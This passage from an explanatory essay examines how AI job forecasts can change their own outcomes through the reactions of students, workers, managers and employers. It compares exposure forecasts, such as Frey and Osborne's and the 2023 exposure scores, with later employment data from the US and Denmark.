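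When fewer students believe a forecast, fewer react to it, so the correct forecast changes. If only half of the students believe the forecaster, each percentage point in the forecast puts off half a student, and the correct forecast is 16%. A forecaster who assumed full belief and published 13.3% would see 16.7% of graduates without jobs. Belief may also depend on the forecaster's record. Someone who predicted 20%, and then saw 10% because students had listened, would look unreliable. Fewer students might then listen next time, which would make the same forecast more accurate.

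The most serious objection in the case of AI is that forecasts contradict each other. Even OpenAI's descriptions of its own framework put software developers in different groups. Suppose that students average ten forecasts that they trust equally. If one forecaster raises a prediction by ten points, the average rises by one point, one fewer student enters and the outcome falls by half a point, so each forecaster can almost ignore their own influence. But many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs draw on the same O\*NET task lists, and often on the 2023 exposure scores too. If a flaw in those sources made all ten predictions ten points too high, the average would rise by ten points and the outcome would fall by five. Disagreement between forecasters therefore protects against reflexivity only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

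## How workers, students and employers respond to AI job forecasts

The earlier example of a reflexive forecast assumed that each percentage point in the published forecast deters one student. How much a real forecast of AI's effect on jobs changes its own outcome depends on how strongly students, workers and employers react to it. Researchers have begun to measure these reactions, mostly by showing people a forecast or an exposure score and asking what they intend to do. Few have been able to observe what people do afterwards, which is what affects the number of claims handlers.

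### Employers who saw their staff's automation scores

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, ran an experiment with German tax advisers. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they emailed the advisers on the official register, using more than 80,000 addresses. The final sample contains 1,736 active firms, and the typical firm has nine employees. Each adviser estimated what share of the core tasks in each of four occupations a computer could already do. A random three quarters of the advisers then saw official figures next to their own estimates, for either two or all four of the occupations.

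The figures came from the Job-Futuromat, a website of the German Federal Employment Agency's research institute. They are exposure scores, but stricter than those from the 2023 rubric because a task counts only if a computer could do it without a person. Tax clerks score 100%, certified tax assistants 80%, tax advisers 62% and auditors 57%. The clerks' score is less startling given that software could handle most of their bookkeeping, payroll and VAT filing before generative AI existed, and German firms were still struggling to recruit them.

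Over 99% of the advisers had guessed a lower figure for clerks. Among those who saw all four official figures, the estimated share rose by 13 percentage points for clerks and by 9 for tax advisers. The table shows how that average change in beliefs affected firms' plans and expectations, except for the last row, which shows an action.

| Outcome | Firms without the information | Effect of the information |
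|---|---|---|
| Expected growth in revenue | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Expected growth in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected growth in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Plans further training for staff | 76% | about +5 points |
| Plans to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | none detectable |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | none detectable |
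| Advertised a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | +0.15 points, not distinguishable from zero |

The advisers seem to have taken a score of 100% to mean that clerks could serve more clients, since they raised their forecast for the revenue a clerk brings in per hour by 7.3 points. They expected to pass on very little of that increase in wages. An employer could instead have taken the score as a sign that the clerk's job was ending.

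To check the hiring plans, Brüll and colleagues matched firms to Germany's largest collection of job adverts. Theirs is one of the few experiments on the subject that measures behaviour. However, the test is not very sensitive. The estimate is compatible with a fall of up to 0.19 percentage points in the share of firms that advertise, about a seventh of the usual rate, and the researchers tracked adverts for only four months.

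The result may also be specific to German tax advice. The government sets fees for many standard services, so a firm whose costs fall gains by taking on more clients. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and an employer who has spent months looking for a clerk is unlikely to dismiss one because of information on a website. Some advisers said that clients want to talk to a person and still hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox. An insurer with plenty of applicants and no such clients might react differently. The information led advisers who already used AI regularly to plan somewhat less hiring, which hints at such a difference, though they also planned fewer dismissals.

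### Managers who watched a video about job losses

Like owners and executives, managers who run teams influence how firms use AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these managers speed up or hold back AI after hearing about its effects. The researchers recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through the online panel Prolific in November 2025 and randomly assigned each one a video of about two minutes. One video summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised exposure scores and early evidence of job losses, and a third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

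The video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. It also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, which put 58% of them below the neutral group's average. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because over 70% of managers already felt positive about AI before watching.

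The managers wanted less AI and fewer staff. If they had concluded that AI could replace their staff, one would expect them to want more AI. Merritt and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for leaving things as they are, and the effect was largest among managers who had been planning to hire. Slower adoption would delay the forecast job losses, but reduced hiring would cause some of them without any AI.

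The managers answered within minutes of watching a video, and the study did not contact them again. Still, learning about automation scores made the German advisers more likely to plan to use AI, while a video that connected such scores to lost jobs made the managers less likely to. How a forecaster presents exposure may therefore matter as much as the score itself, which makes the public's reaction harder to account for in advance.

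### Workers who learned about their own occupation

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, used the same Job-Futuromat scores with employees. They surveyed 3,012 working people in Germany in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and showed a random group the official score for their own occupation. Two thirds of all respondents had underestimated their occupation's score. The error was greatest among people in occupations with scores of 50% or more, who typically guessed 30% when the official score was 75%.

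In those highly automatable occupations, the information raised people's stated likelihood of taking at least 120 hours of further training in the next two years by 4.6 points, from 37.6%. Their stated likelihood of retraining for a different occupation rose by 5.2 points. Neither changed significantly in less automatable occupations, which is consistent with people responding to the score itself and not just to a survey about automation.

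The survey also tested behaviour in a small way by letting respondents request information about courses and ways to pay for them. Those who had seen their score requested it no more often than the others. Even if a score persuades someone that training is wise, it doesn't remove the barriers that respondents named, such as money (about 45%), a lack of support from their employer (45%) and a lack of time (35%).

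Heß and Miano (2026), in *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, also asked people whether they would leave their occupation and followed up with them nine months later. They invited full-time German employees aged 20 to 50 by letter in November 2024, and 4,506 gave usable answers. One group read that structural change was putting more jobs at risk, then saw the share of automatable tasks in their own occupation and in two similar occupations with higher typical pay. Other groups learned about pay or about training and licence requirements in the two alternatives, and some received a combination.

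The table shows the effect of the automation information on its own. The percentages are workers' average estimates of the chance that they would look for each kind of job in the next 12 months.

| Job the worker might look for | Without information, at first | Effect at first | Without information, nine months later | Effect nine months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one of the two suggested occupations | 14.4% | +4.8 points | 14.1% | +8.1 points |
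| In any other occupation | 23.0% | +4.0 points | 25.9% | +2.1 points, not significant |
| In the worker's own occupation | 35.2% | +1.4 points, not significant | 35.5% | −3.1 points, not significant |

An effect on intentions that lasts nine months is unusual and impressive, and the effect of information about automation lasted better than that of information about pay. But the evidence is limited because only 218 workers received the automation information alone, and 38% of all participants answered the second survey. Among those who had also learned about training and licences, the estimated effects add up to less than one point after nine months. The lasting effect also concerns the two suggested occupations, while the rise in workers' general willingness to look outside their occupation was no longer detectable.

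Newspaper forecasts may well have weaker effects, because they do not usually come with two suggestions for a similar, better-paid job. Heß and Miano do not yet report whether anyone changed jobs, but they have linked the answers to official employment records, which will eventually show that.

General predictions seem to have less effect than personal scores. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was given no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the short timelines barely changed people's estimates of when jobs would be lost, or their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. Only the 2060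 date significantly raised their worry about losing their own jobs, and the researchers suggest it may have seemed more credible. Forecasters who name an early date to make people act might therefore persuade fewer people. The experiment measured attitudes only once, and American views may have changed since.

### Students and their choice of subject

Students can react to forecasts more easily than employees, because a first-year student who changes subject loses a few months of study and no salary. In October 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, surveyed 3,801 American college students. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 16% said they had already switched subject because of what AI might do. Among bachelor's students, 13% said they had switched and 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to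 changing.

Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* puts the share of students who changed majors at 16% overall and 25% among technology students. The students came from a panel that anyone can choose to join, and people who change subject usually have several reasons. The question also leaves out which way they moved. If the 25% figure groups students by their present subject, some of them may have moved into technology because of AI rather than left it.

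Two analyses of enrolment figures reached opposite conclusions about whether students are moving toward or away from AI. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found that enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in the 2025–26 academic year, while enrolment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. The economists rated more than 180 majors by the automation risk of the jobs that recent graduates hold, and found no such pattern before the 2024–25 year. They concluded that students are moving away from AI.

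Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds that students are moving towards subjects more exposed to AI. The think tank sorted 39 groups of degrees by their 2023 β scores, which measure exposure to AI, and found that enrolment in the most exposed fifth was 8% higher than in 2017. Enrolment in computer and information sciences fell 8% between 2024 and 2025, but growth in engineering and other exposed subjects more than made up for it.

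The two analyses agree on most of the facts. They disagree mainly because Goldman Sachs counts engineering among the safer fields and the think tank counts it among the most exposed, so growth in engineering is a move away from AI in one analysis and towards it in the other. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared six projections of occupational exposure and found marked differences, so such conflicts are likely to recur.

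The result also depends on the starting year. A comparison with 2017 includes five years before ChatGPT was released. For 2024 to 2025 alone, the Economic Innovation Group reports that growth tended to be weaker in more exposed subjects, though the trend falls just short of statistical significance. That is closer to the Goldman Sachs result than the group's headline suggests. The safest conclusion is that students are leaving computing, but not exposed subjects as a whole.

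Students may be reacting to the labour market rather than to forecasts. Pierfrancesco Mei, one of the Goldman Sachs economists, points out that students tend to move towards fields where jobs and pay have recently grown, as they do in a cobweb cycle. A student who leaves computer science because last year's graduates can't find work would do so even if nobody had published a forecast. Mei suspects that students are adjusting faster this time because the disruption is so prominent in the news. That part of the reaction would be reflexive, but enrolment data cannot separate it from the response to the labour market.

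Two registered trials could show whether information about AI changes students' real choices, because each gives that information to a random group and plans to track what students later do. Cullen et al. (2026, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*) plan to email more than 100,000 young people in Denmark who are finishing or have recently finished school. Some will learn what share of tasks AI can already do in two fields they are considering, and the researchers hope to link the answers to records of applications and enrolment. Chuan et al. (2026, *Adapting to AI*) aim to recruit 3,000 students at Michigan State University. Half will explore a chart that ranks occupations by exposure to AI, and the other half a chart that sorts the same occupations by first letter. The researchers will then track majors, graduation and jobs until 2036.

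Neither trial has posted results. Their registry entries, last updated in June and April 2026, list both as in development. The best evidence that students act on labour market forecasts is still de Koning's Dutch experiment. It used ordinary job forecasts, and nobody knows whether pupils would give as much weight to predictions about AI.

### Job cuts made before AI can do the work

Executives have the power to make a forecast of job losses come true directly, and many say that they are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In December 2025 Thomas Davenport, an academic who writes about AI in business, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives. HRTech Cube's *Study* gives the coverage as 11 countries and 32 industries. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter, quotes the main results:

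- 39% had made low to moderate cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI.
- 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI.
- 29% were hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI.
- 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use.

HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring and that "another 60%" had cut staff. The 90% is almost certainly the sum of the first three figures above, so it already includes the 60%.

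If these answers are accurate, large cuts in anticipation of AI were ten times as common as large cuts due to AI already in use. An insurer that dismisses claims handlers because of a belief about software that can't yet replace them resembles the bank in Merton's example. The layoffs may also make the software less useful. A researcher who studied millions of employees' reviews of their jobs argues in Fortune (2026) that layoffs attributed to AI sour the remaining staff on the technology, and that their attitude is among the strongest predictors of whether AI raises productivity.

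These percentages are shares of firms, so a company that cut five jobs counts as much as one that cut 5,000. A survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond can be used to estimate the number of jobs affected. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 734 American finance chiefs and other senior financial executives surveyed near the end of 2025. Asked which roles AI would replace, 44% named at least one, 50% said none and 6% were unsure.

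The executives also estimated AI's effect on their total headcount in 2026. Their answers, weighted to represent the economy, imply about 502,000 fewer jobs (margin of error 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% on average, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. About three quarters of the expected losses were in finance and high-skill services. They also expected routine clerical workers' share of staff to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028.

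Press coverage made the 502,000 figure sound more dramatic. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, compares it with the 55,000 layoffs that American employers attributed to AI in 2025. But the 55,000 are announced dismissals, while the 502,000 is the expected net change in jobs, which includes posts that firms leave empty when somebody retires. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Angelo that the figure was not the doomsday scenario of the headlines.

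Executives also tend to expect bigger cuts than they make. *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, and 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. McKinsey may not have surveyed the same organisations both times, but a gap this large is hard to explain by a change in the sample alone. The result was similarly modest in a survey by S&P Global, where the share of firms reporting AI-related job losses over the past year was five percentage points higher than the share reporting gains.

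Executives' forecasts of job cuts also depend on who asks them and how. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, described in Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. But in the survey reported in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), American chief executives were more likely to expect AI to add staff than to remove them. Quoting either survey alone would mislead readers about employers' plans.

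### AI as an excuse

Many observers doubt that AI has much to do with these cuts. Work Forward argues that executives mention AI to look efficient to investors and to frighten the remaining staff into using it. It quotes a *Financial Times* columnist who notes that AI sounds better as a reason than protecting profit margins. On this view, the forecasts change how companies explain the cuts but not how many jobs they cut.

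Some evidence fits this explanation. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, which Angelo (2026) also covered, 80% of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion reported cutting staff, and the cuts were unrelated to the returns from AI. But the result could be the same if executives sincerely expected AI to do the work and were wrong. The gap between anticipated and actual use in the survey by Davenport and Srinivasan is ambiguous for the same reason.

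Some evidence suggests that AI is not just an excuse for job cuts. Executives have less to gain from impressing investors in an academic survey than in a public announcement, yet 44% of the finance chiefs named roles that AI would replace. If AI were mainly an excuse, many firms would probably blame it for past cuts, but only 14% of McKinsey's respondents did. Neither point is conclusive, because executives may come to believe the story they tell investors.

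Suppose an insurer dismisses ten claims handlers and says that AI is the reason. There are at least three possibilities:

- It would have dismissed the same ten handlers anyway, to save money. The forecast had no effect.
- It had to dismiss ten people and chose handlers because a forecast said that their work would soon disappear. Total job losses are the same, but the forecast changed which occupation shrank.
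- It would have kept everyone if nobody had predicted that AI would do the work. The forecast caused the job losses.

Survey respondents asked whether a cut was due to AI can answer yes in all three cases. Exposure forecasts concern particular occupations, so the middle case matters as much to a forecaster as the last one, even though it would make no difference to total employment. I suspect the middle case is also the most common, since a firm under pressure to cut costs needs some way to decide whom to dismiss.

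When an employer blames AI for layoffs it made to save money, the excuse can affect other people's decisions. A student who reads that an insurer has replaced ten claims handlers with AI cannot tell that the insurer was short of money, and may choose another career, just as they might after reading a forecast of job losses.

### Whose reactions can change the outcome

Students are the group most likely to make a forecast for their own field fail. In the earlier example, 100 students enter a field that can absorb 60, and 20% of the graduates lack jobs. If ten fewer students enter, that share drops to 15%. A 10% fall in enrolment could have a larger effect, because enrolment counts students in every year of a course. If a four-year course has the same number of students in each year and nobody changes subject midway, the first-year class has to shrink by 40% for total enrolment to fall by 10%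 in one year. In the example, 60 students would then enter and all the graduates would find jobs.

The true fall in new computing students probably lies between those extremes, since some students switch after they start. The fall will affect how many graduates are looking for work around the end of the decade, and so their pay and chances of getting a job. It will have much less effect on how many programmers employers want, unless a shortage of graduates pushes up pay. Forecasts of graduate unemployment in computing therefore need to allow for students' reactions far more than forecasts of total programming jobs do. The share of the fall caused by forecasts, rather than by a weak job market, will remain unknown until the Danish or Michigan trial has results.

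Employers can act within months, but the cuts they expect are small compared with many exposure forecasts. If an insurer with 1,000 staff, including 100 claims handlers, cuts 0.7% of its posts, it loses seven. Even if all seven are claims handlers, that is 7% of them, far below the 30% in the simple forecast. But the insurer might save those seven posts by hiring three junior handlers that year instead of ten. If all ten insurers that share a training college did this, the college would receive 30 trainees. If it needed 50 to stay open, it would close, and junior recruitment would end at all ten insurers. Employers who respond to a forecast by cutting the entry-level posts that an occupation depends on can therefore make it come true. The evidence that forecasts cause such cuts comes from executives' own accounts, and the one experiment that checked job adverts found no effect in an occupation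 with a severe staff shortage.

For now, forecasters can most safely ignore the reactions of experienced workers. The German experiments raised the share who said they would train or look for other work by about five to eight points, but no study has yet shown experienced workers doing either because of a forecast. Managers' reactions may matter more. If the reluctance they reported after the video about job losses lasts, and they have the authority to act on it, repeated warnings about displacement could slow AI adoption and delay the predicted losses. Nobody has yet tested whether that reluctance lasts beyond the survey.

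## How exposure forecasts have compared with later outcomes

Whether an exposure forecast has come true depends on what it predicted. Suppose a forecaster rates claims handlers as highly exposed to AI and damage inspectors as barely exposed. Five years later, software does most of the handlers' paperwork, and insurers employ 5% fewer handlers and 5% more inspectors. Handlers who are good on the phone earn more than before, and those who were best with documents earn less.

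The forecaster correctly predicted which occupation would change and which would lose employment relative to the other. A prediction of fewer jobs overall would have been wrong, because the total is still 200. A prediction that AI would cut handlers' pay would have been right for some handlers and wrong for others. A forecast can therefore be right about some of these outcomes and wrong about others, whether the content of work, relative employment, total employment or individual pay. Most tests of exposure forecasts cover only relative employment.

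### Accountants, bookkeepers and radiologists

In the best-known forecast from before generative AI, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They expected jobs that depended on perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence to be safer, because engineers found these hard to automate.

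"The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. More than a decade later, according to Silicon Continent, the United States has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. Luis Garicano thinks the outlooks differ because a clerk mostly records transactions, which is a weak bundle (its tasks are easy to separate), while an accountant interprets the law for a particular client and is legally responsible for the audit.

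The contrast is not conclusive, because the growth and the decline are themselves forecasts. Clerks had also been losing jobs since the 1980s, so a forecaster could have predicted their decline without any score. Frey and Osborne estimated whether computers could do a job and gave only a loose date. Many people read the 94% as a prediction of job losses within ten years, and the number of accountants is evidence against that prediction.

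*Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's whole list with employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. Occupations they had placed at high or moderate risk did worse on employment than those at low risk, so the ranking had some value for predicting relative employment. Pay rose in all three groups. The paper also reviews newer AI's progress on the three obstacles to automation that Frey and Osborne relied on. AI has advanced on all three, so a ranking that held up until 2024 may not hold for the next decade.

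The same paper finds that occupations with high scores on Microsoft's Copilot measure gained jobs and pay over the five years. This is a weak test of the measure because ChatGPT appeared more than halfway through the period. Tomlinson and colleagues also built the measure from conversations in 2024, so nobody could have used it to forecast in 2019.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as telling a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

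Ten years later, radiologists are in greater demand, and the American College of Radiology calls the shortage a crisis. Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. But Hinton was largely right that AI would become good at reading scans. The College lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports.

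Hinton wrongly treated reading scans as the whole job. Radiologists also check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them and sign the report. An ageing population also needed more scans, regardless of AI, so the shortage of radiologists doesn't show that AI raised demand for them. His advice to stop training radiologists could have done more harm than his forecast, because training takes years and the shortage would now be worse if hospitals had stopped in 2016.

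Radiologists have done well for ten years, and people who doubt forecasts of job losses often cite them. But their experience is evidence only about AI that does some of a job's tasks. It is consistent with the O-ring model, in which the value of the remaining worker rises until software can do the last task well enough, and then collapses.

### Young workers in American payroll data

The 2023 exposure scores allow a fairer test because they were published before most of the outcomes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sort occupations by β score into five groups, from least to most exposed.

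These data do not show the widespread job losses that were forecast. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022 there were therefore 89 in 2026, but there would have been 110 if these jobs had kept pace with the others. The shortfall is

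1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. The rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs fell, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Base pay has hardly adjusted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment of the youngest workers fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for older workers.

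How much of the gap researchers attribute to AI depends on what else they take into account. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate is hard to distinguish from zero if its size is less than about twice its standard error.

| Comparison adjusted for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
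|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points (3.6) | −19.3 points (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points (4.1) | −17.4 points (3.8) |
| Working from home | −15.2 points (4.6) | −18.5 points (4.7) |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points (5.3) | −5.9 points (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 points (5.7) | −5.1 points (7.5) |

Adjusting for interest rates or remote work, the two most common alternative explanations, makes little difference to the gap. Adjusting for education at least halves it and leaves it hard to distinguish from zero. This may be because employers cut back on young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed occupations employ many graduates. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that either could be true.

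The researchers also advise caution because employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and because the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

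In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of American households. They had three LLMs rate about 99,000 subtasks for four stages of AI, from the systems that preceded chatbots to today's agents. They then compared the rise in each occupation's score with what happened to its workers between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026.

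Occupations whose scores rose by one standard deviation more, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job, lost about 8% of their workers under 30. Over three-year periods that ended in 2025, the losses were only 3% to 5%. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such pattern. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which again suggests that employers hired less rather than dismissed more people.

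Total employment showed no significant change, but the survey is too small to distinguish a 2% fall from no fall. People under 30 make up about a quarter of the workers in these occupations, so an 8% loss among them cuts the total by about 2%. Dominski and colleagues say their estimate for total employment is about that size.

The exposure scores fit the details of the decline poorly. AI's abilities advanced most in technical occupations, which contribute little to the decline. Most of it comes from office work, particularly customer service, and from young people without a degree. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. A single score for each occupation could not have predicted such different outcomes for younger and older workers.

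The word "decline" can also mislead, because a relative decline doesn't necessarily mean that fewer young people have jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers in exposed jobs with young workers elsewhere, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. If young people's employment grew by 2% in exposed jobs and by 10% in others, while older workers' employment grew equally in both, the result would be a relative decline of eight percentage points. The paper also repeats the calculation for earlier periods, when employment in exposed jobs fell for both age groups. Recently it has fallen only for the young, so the latest pattern is not simply a repeat of a general downturn in office work.

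### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

Danish records can show whether the employers who hire fewer young people are the ones using AI, which a comparison of occupations can't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The latest round, from late 2024, has about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation.

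In 2024, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to. Those who used chatbots without encouragement earned 4% more. These gaps don't show that AI raised pay, because the users already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours had changed since November 2022, they found no difference between users and non-users, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Daily users and people who reported saving over an hour a day did no better or worse.

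Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark. The fall is no greater at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, even those that also pay for a business version and train their staff. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that firms adopting AI are not driving the decline.

That doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause. If firms hire fewer juniors because they expect better AI soon, whether or not they use it now, adopters and non-adopters will both cut back, and comparing them won't reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility, and some executives have said in surveys that they cut jobs in anticipation of AI. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before the widespread use of AI agents at work, which Dominski and colleagues date to January 2026.

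The content of work did change. About 8% of chatbot users in workplaces with no AI initiative had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology, compared with about 17% where employers promoted it. For example, marketing staff wrote prompts for advertising copy, and teachers checked for homework that pupils had generated with AI. Among all users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, usually for better-paid work, but too few moved to affect the average. The exposure scores identified occupations where work was changing, but a forecast of falling pay or hours based on them would have been wrong as of the end of 2024.

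Several other studies from 2026 found little displacement. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no significant effect of AI on job adverts or layoffs in more exposed American occupations, and could rule out anything close to mass displacement. Dominski and colleagues cite three studies of Nordic administrative records that show little effect on young workers, and one showing that unemployment among recent American graduates had not risen by the summer of 2026.

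Hartley and colleagues also surveyed workers, who on average saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The researchers say that these fears "are not borne out". But they first asked all workers, including those who don't use AI, in March 2026, so the two years end in March 2028. Although layoffs so far are far below what workers fear, data on past layoffs cannot show that the workers are wrong about the full two years.

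The timing of the hiring slowdown is also disputed. Brookings describes research by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job adverts fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in early 2022, before ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates explain that timing better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers has kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Both findings can be true if interest rates started the slowdown and something else, possibly AI, has prolonged it.

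### Why comparing occupations misses the total effect

All the comparisons so far measure how workers exposed to AI fared relative to other workers. The gap between the two groups can be the same whether AI destroys jobs overall or creates them. Suppose that without AI there would be 100 claims handlers, who are more exposed, and 100 damage inspectors, who are less exposed. If AI leaves 80 handlers and 100 inspectors, 20 jobs are lost. If it leaves 100 handlers and 120 inspectors, 20 jobs are gained. In both cases there are 20 fewer handlers than inspectors.

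| What AI leads to | Handlers | Inspectors | Difference | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten handlers lose their jobs and stop working | 90 | 100 | 10 | −10 |
| Five handlers lose their jobs and become inspectors | 95 | 105 | 10 | 0 |
| Fifteen handlers lose their jobs and cut their spending, which costs five inspectors theirs | 85 | 95 | 10 | −20 |
| Cheaper insurance keeps the handlers busy and creates work for ten more inspectors | 100 | 110 | 10 | +10 |

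In the regression used earlier, g = a + b × s, comparing the two occupations gives an estimate of b, the extra change that goes with a higher score. Any effect AI has on all occupations equally is included in a, along with the effects of interest rates, population growth and everything else that happened in those years. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. More data on the same two occupations would make the estimate of b more precise but would not show AI's total effect.

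The problem affects the 19% shortfall among young Americans, because some of the growth in less exposed jobs may consist of people who would have taken exposed ones. Total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9%. If AI had only moved young people from exposed to less exposed jobs, without changing that total, and both groups of jobs would otherwise have changed equally, employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by 1.9% without AI. It fell by 11%, which left it 9% below that level. Part of the 19% would then come from counting the same people twice, as missing from exposed jobs and as extra workers in less exposed ones.

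Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the missing intercept is close to zero in Denmark. In their model, firms that adopt AI affect other firms only if the adopters' own hiring or pay changes, for example because they expand and poach staff. The researchers found no such change. The 11 occupations they studied also kept a stable 20% share of the country's hours and earnings. Their argument is sound for the effects of using AI, but again not for the effects of anticipating it, because an expectation that every firm shares would not show up in a comparison between firms.

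Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate an effect for the whole economy. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, both economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied how quickly people lose and find jobs. If a share s of workers loses a job each month and a share f of the unemployed finds one, unemployment settles at

u = s ÷ (s + f)

With a job-loss rate (s) of 1.5% and a job-finding rate (f) of 30%, unemployment settles at 4.8%. If f falls to 28.6%, it settles at 5.0%, even though the job-loss rate has not changed. Ahn and Carollo found that since LLMs arrived, the job-finding rate has dropped more for highly exposed workers in industries that adopt AI, while job losses show little difference. They estimate that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains once booms and recessions have passed, by about 0.2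 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million.

Ahn and Carollo stress that the estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that AI explains why the groups diverged, and it leaves out people who have given up looking for work and any jobs AI has created through higher spending. Hiring of the exposed workers has recently shown signs of recovery.

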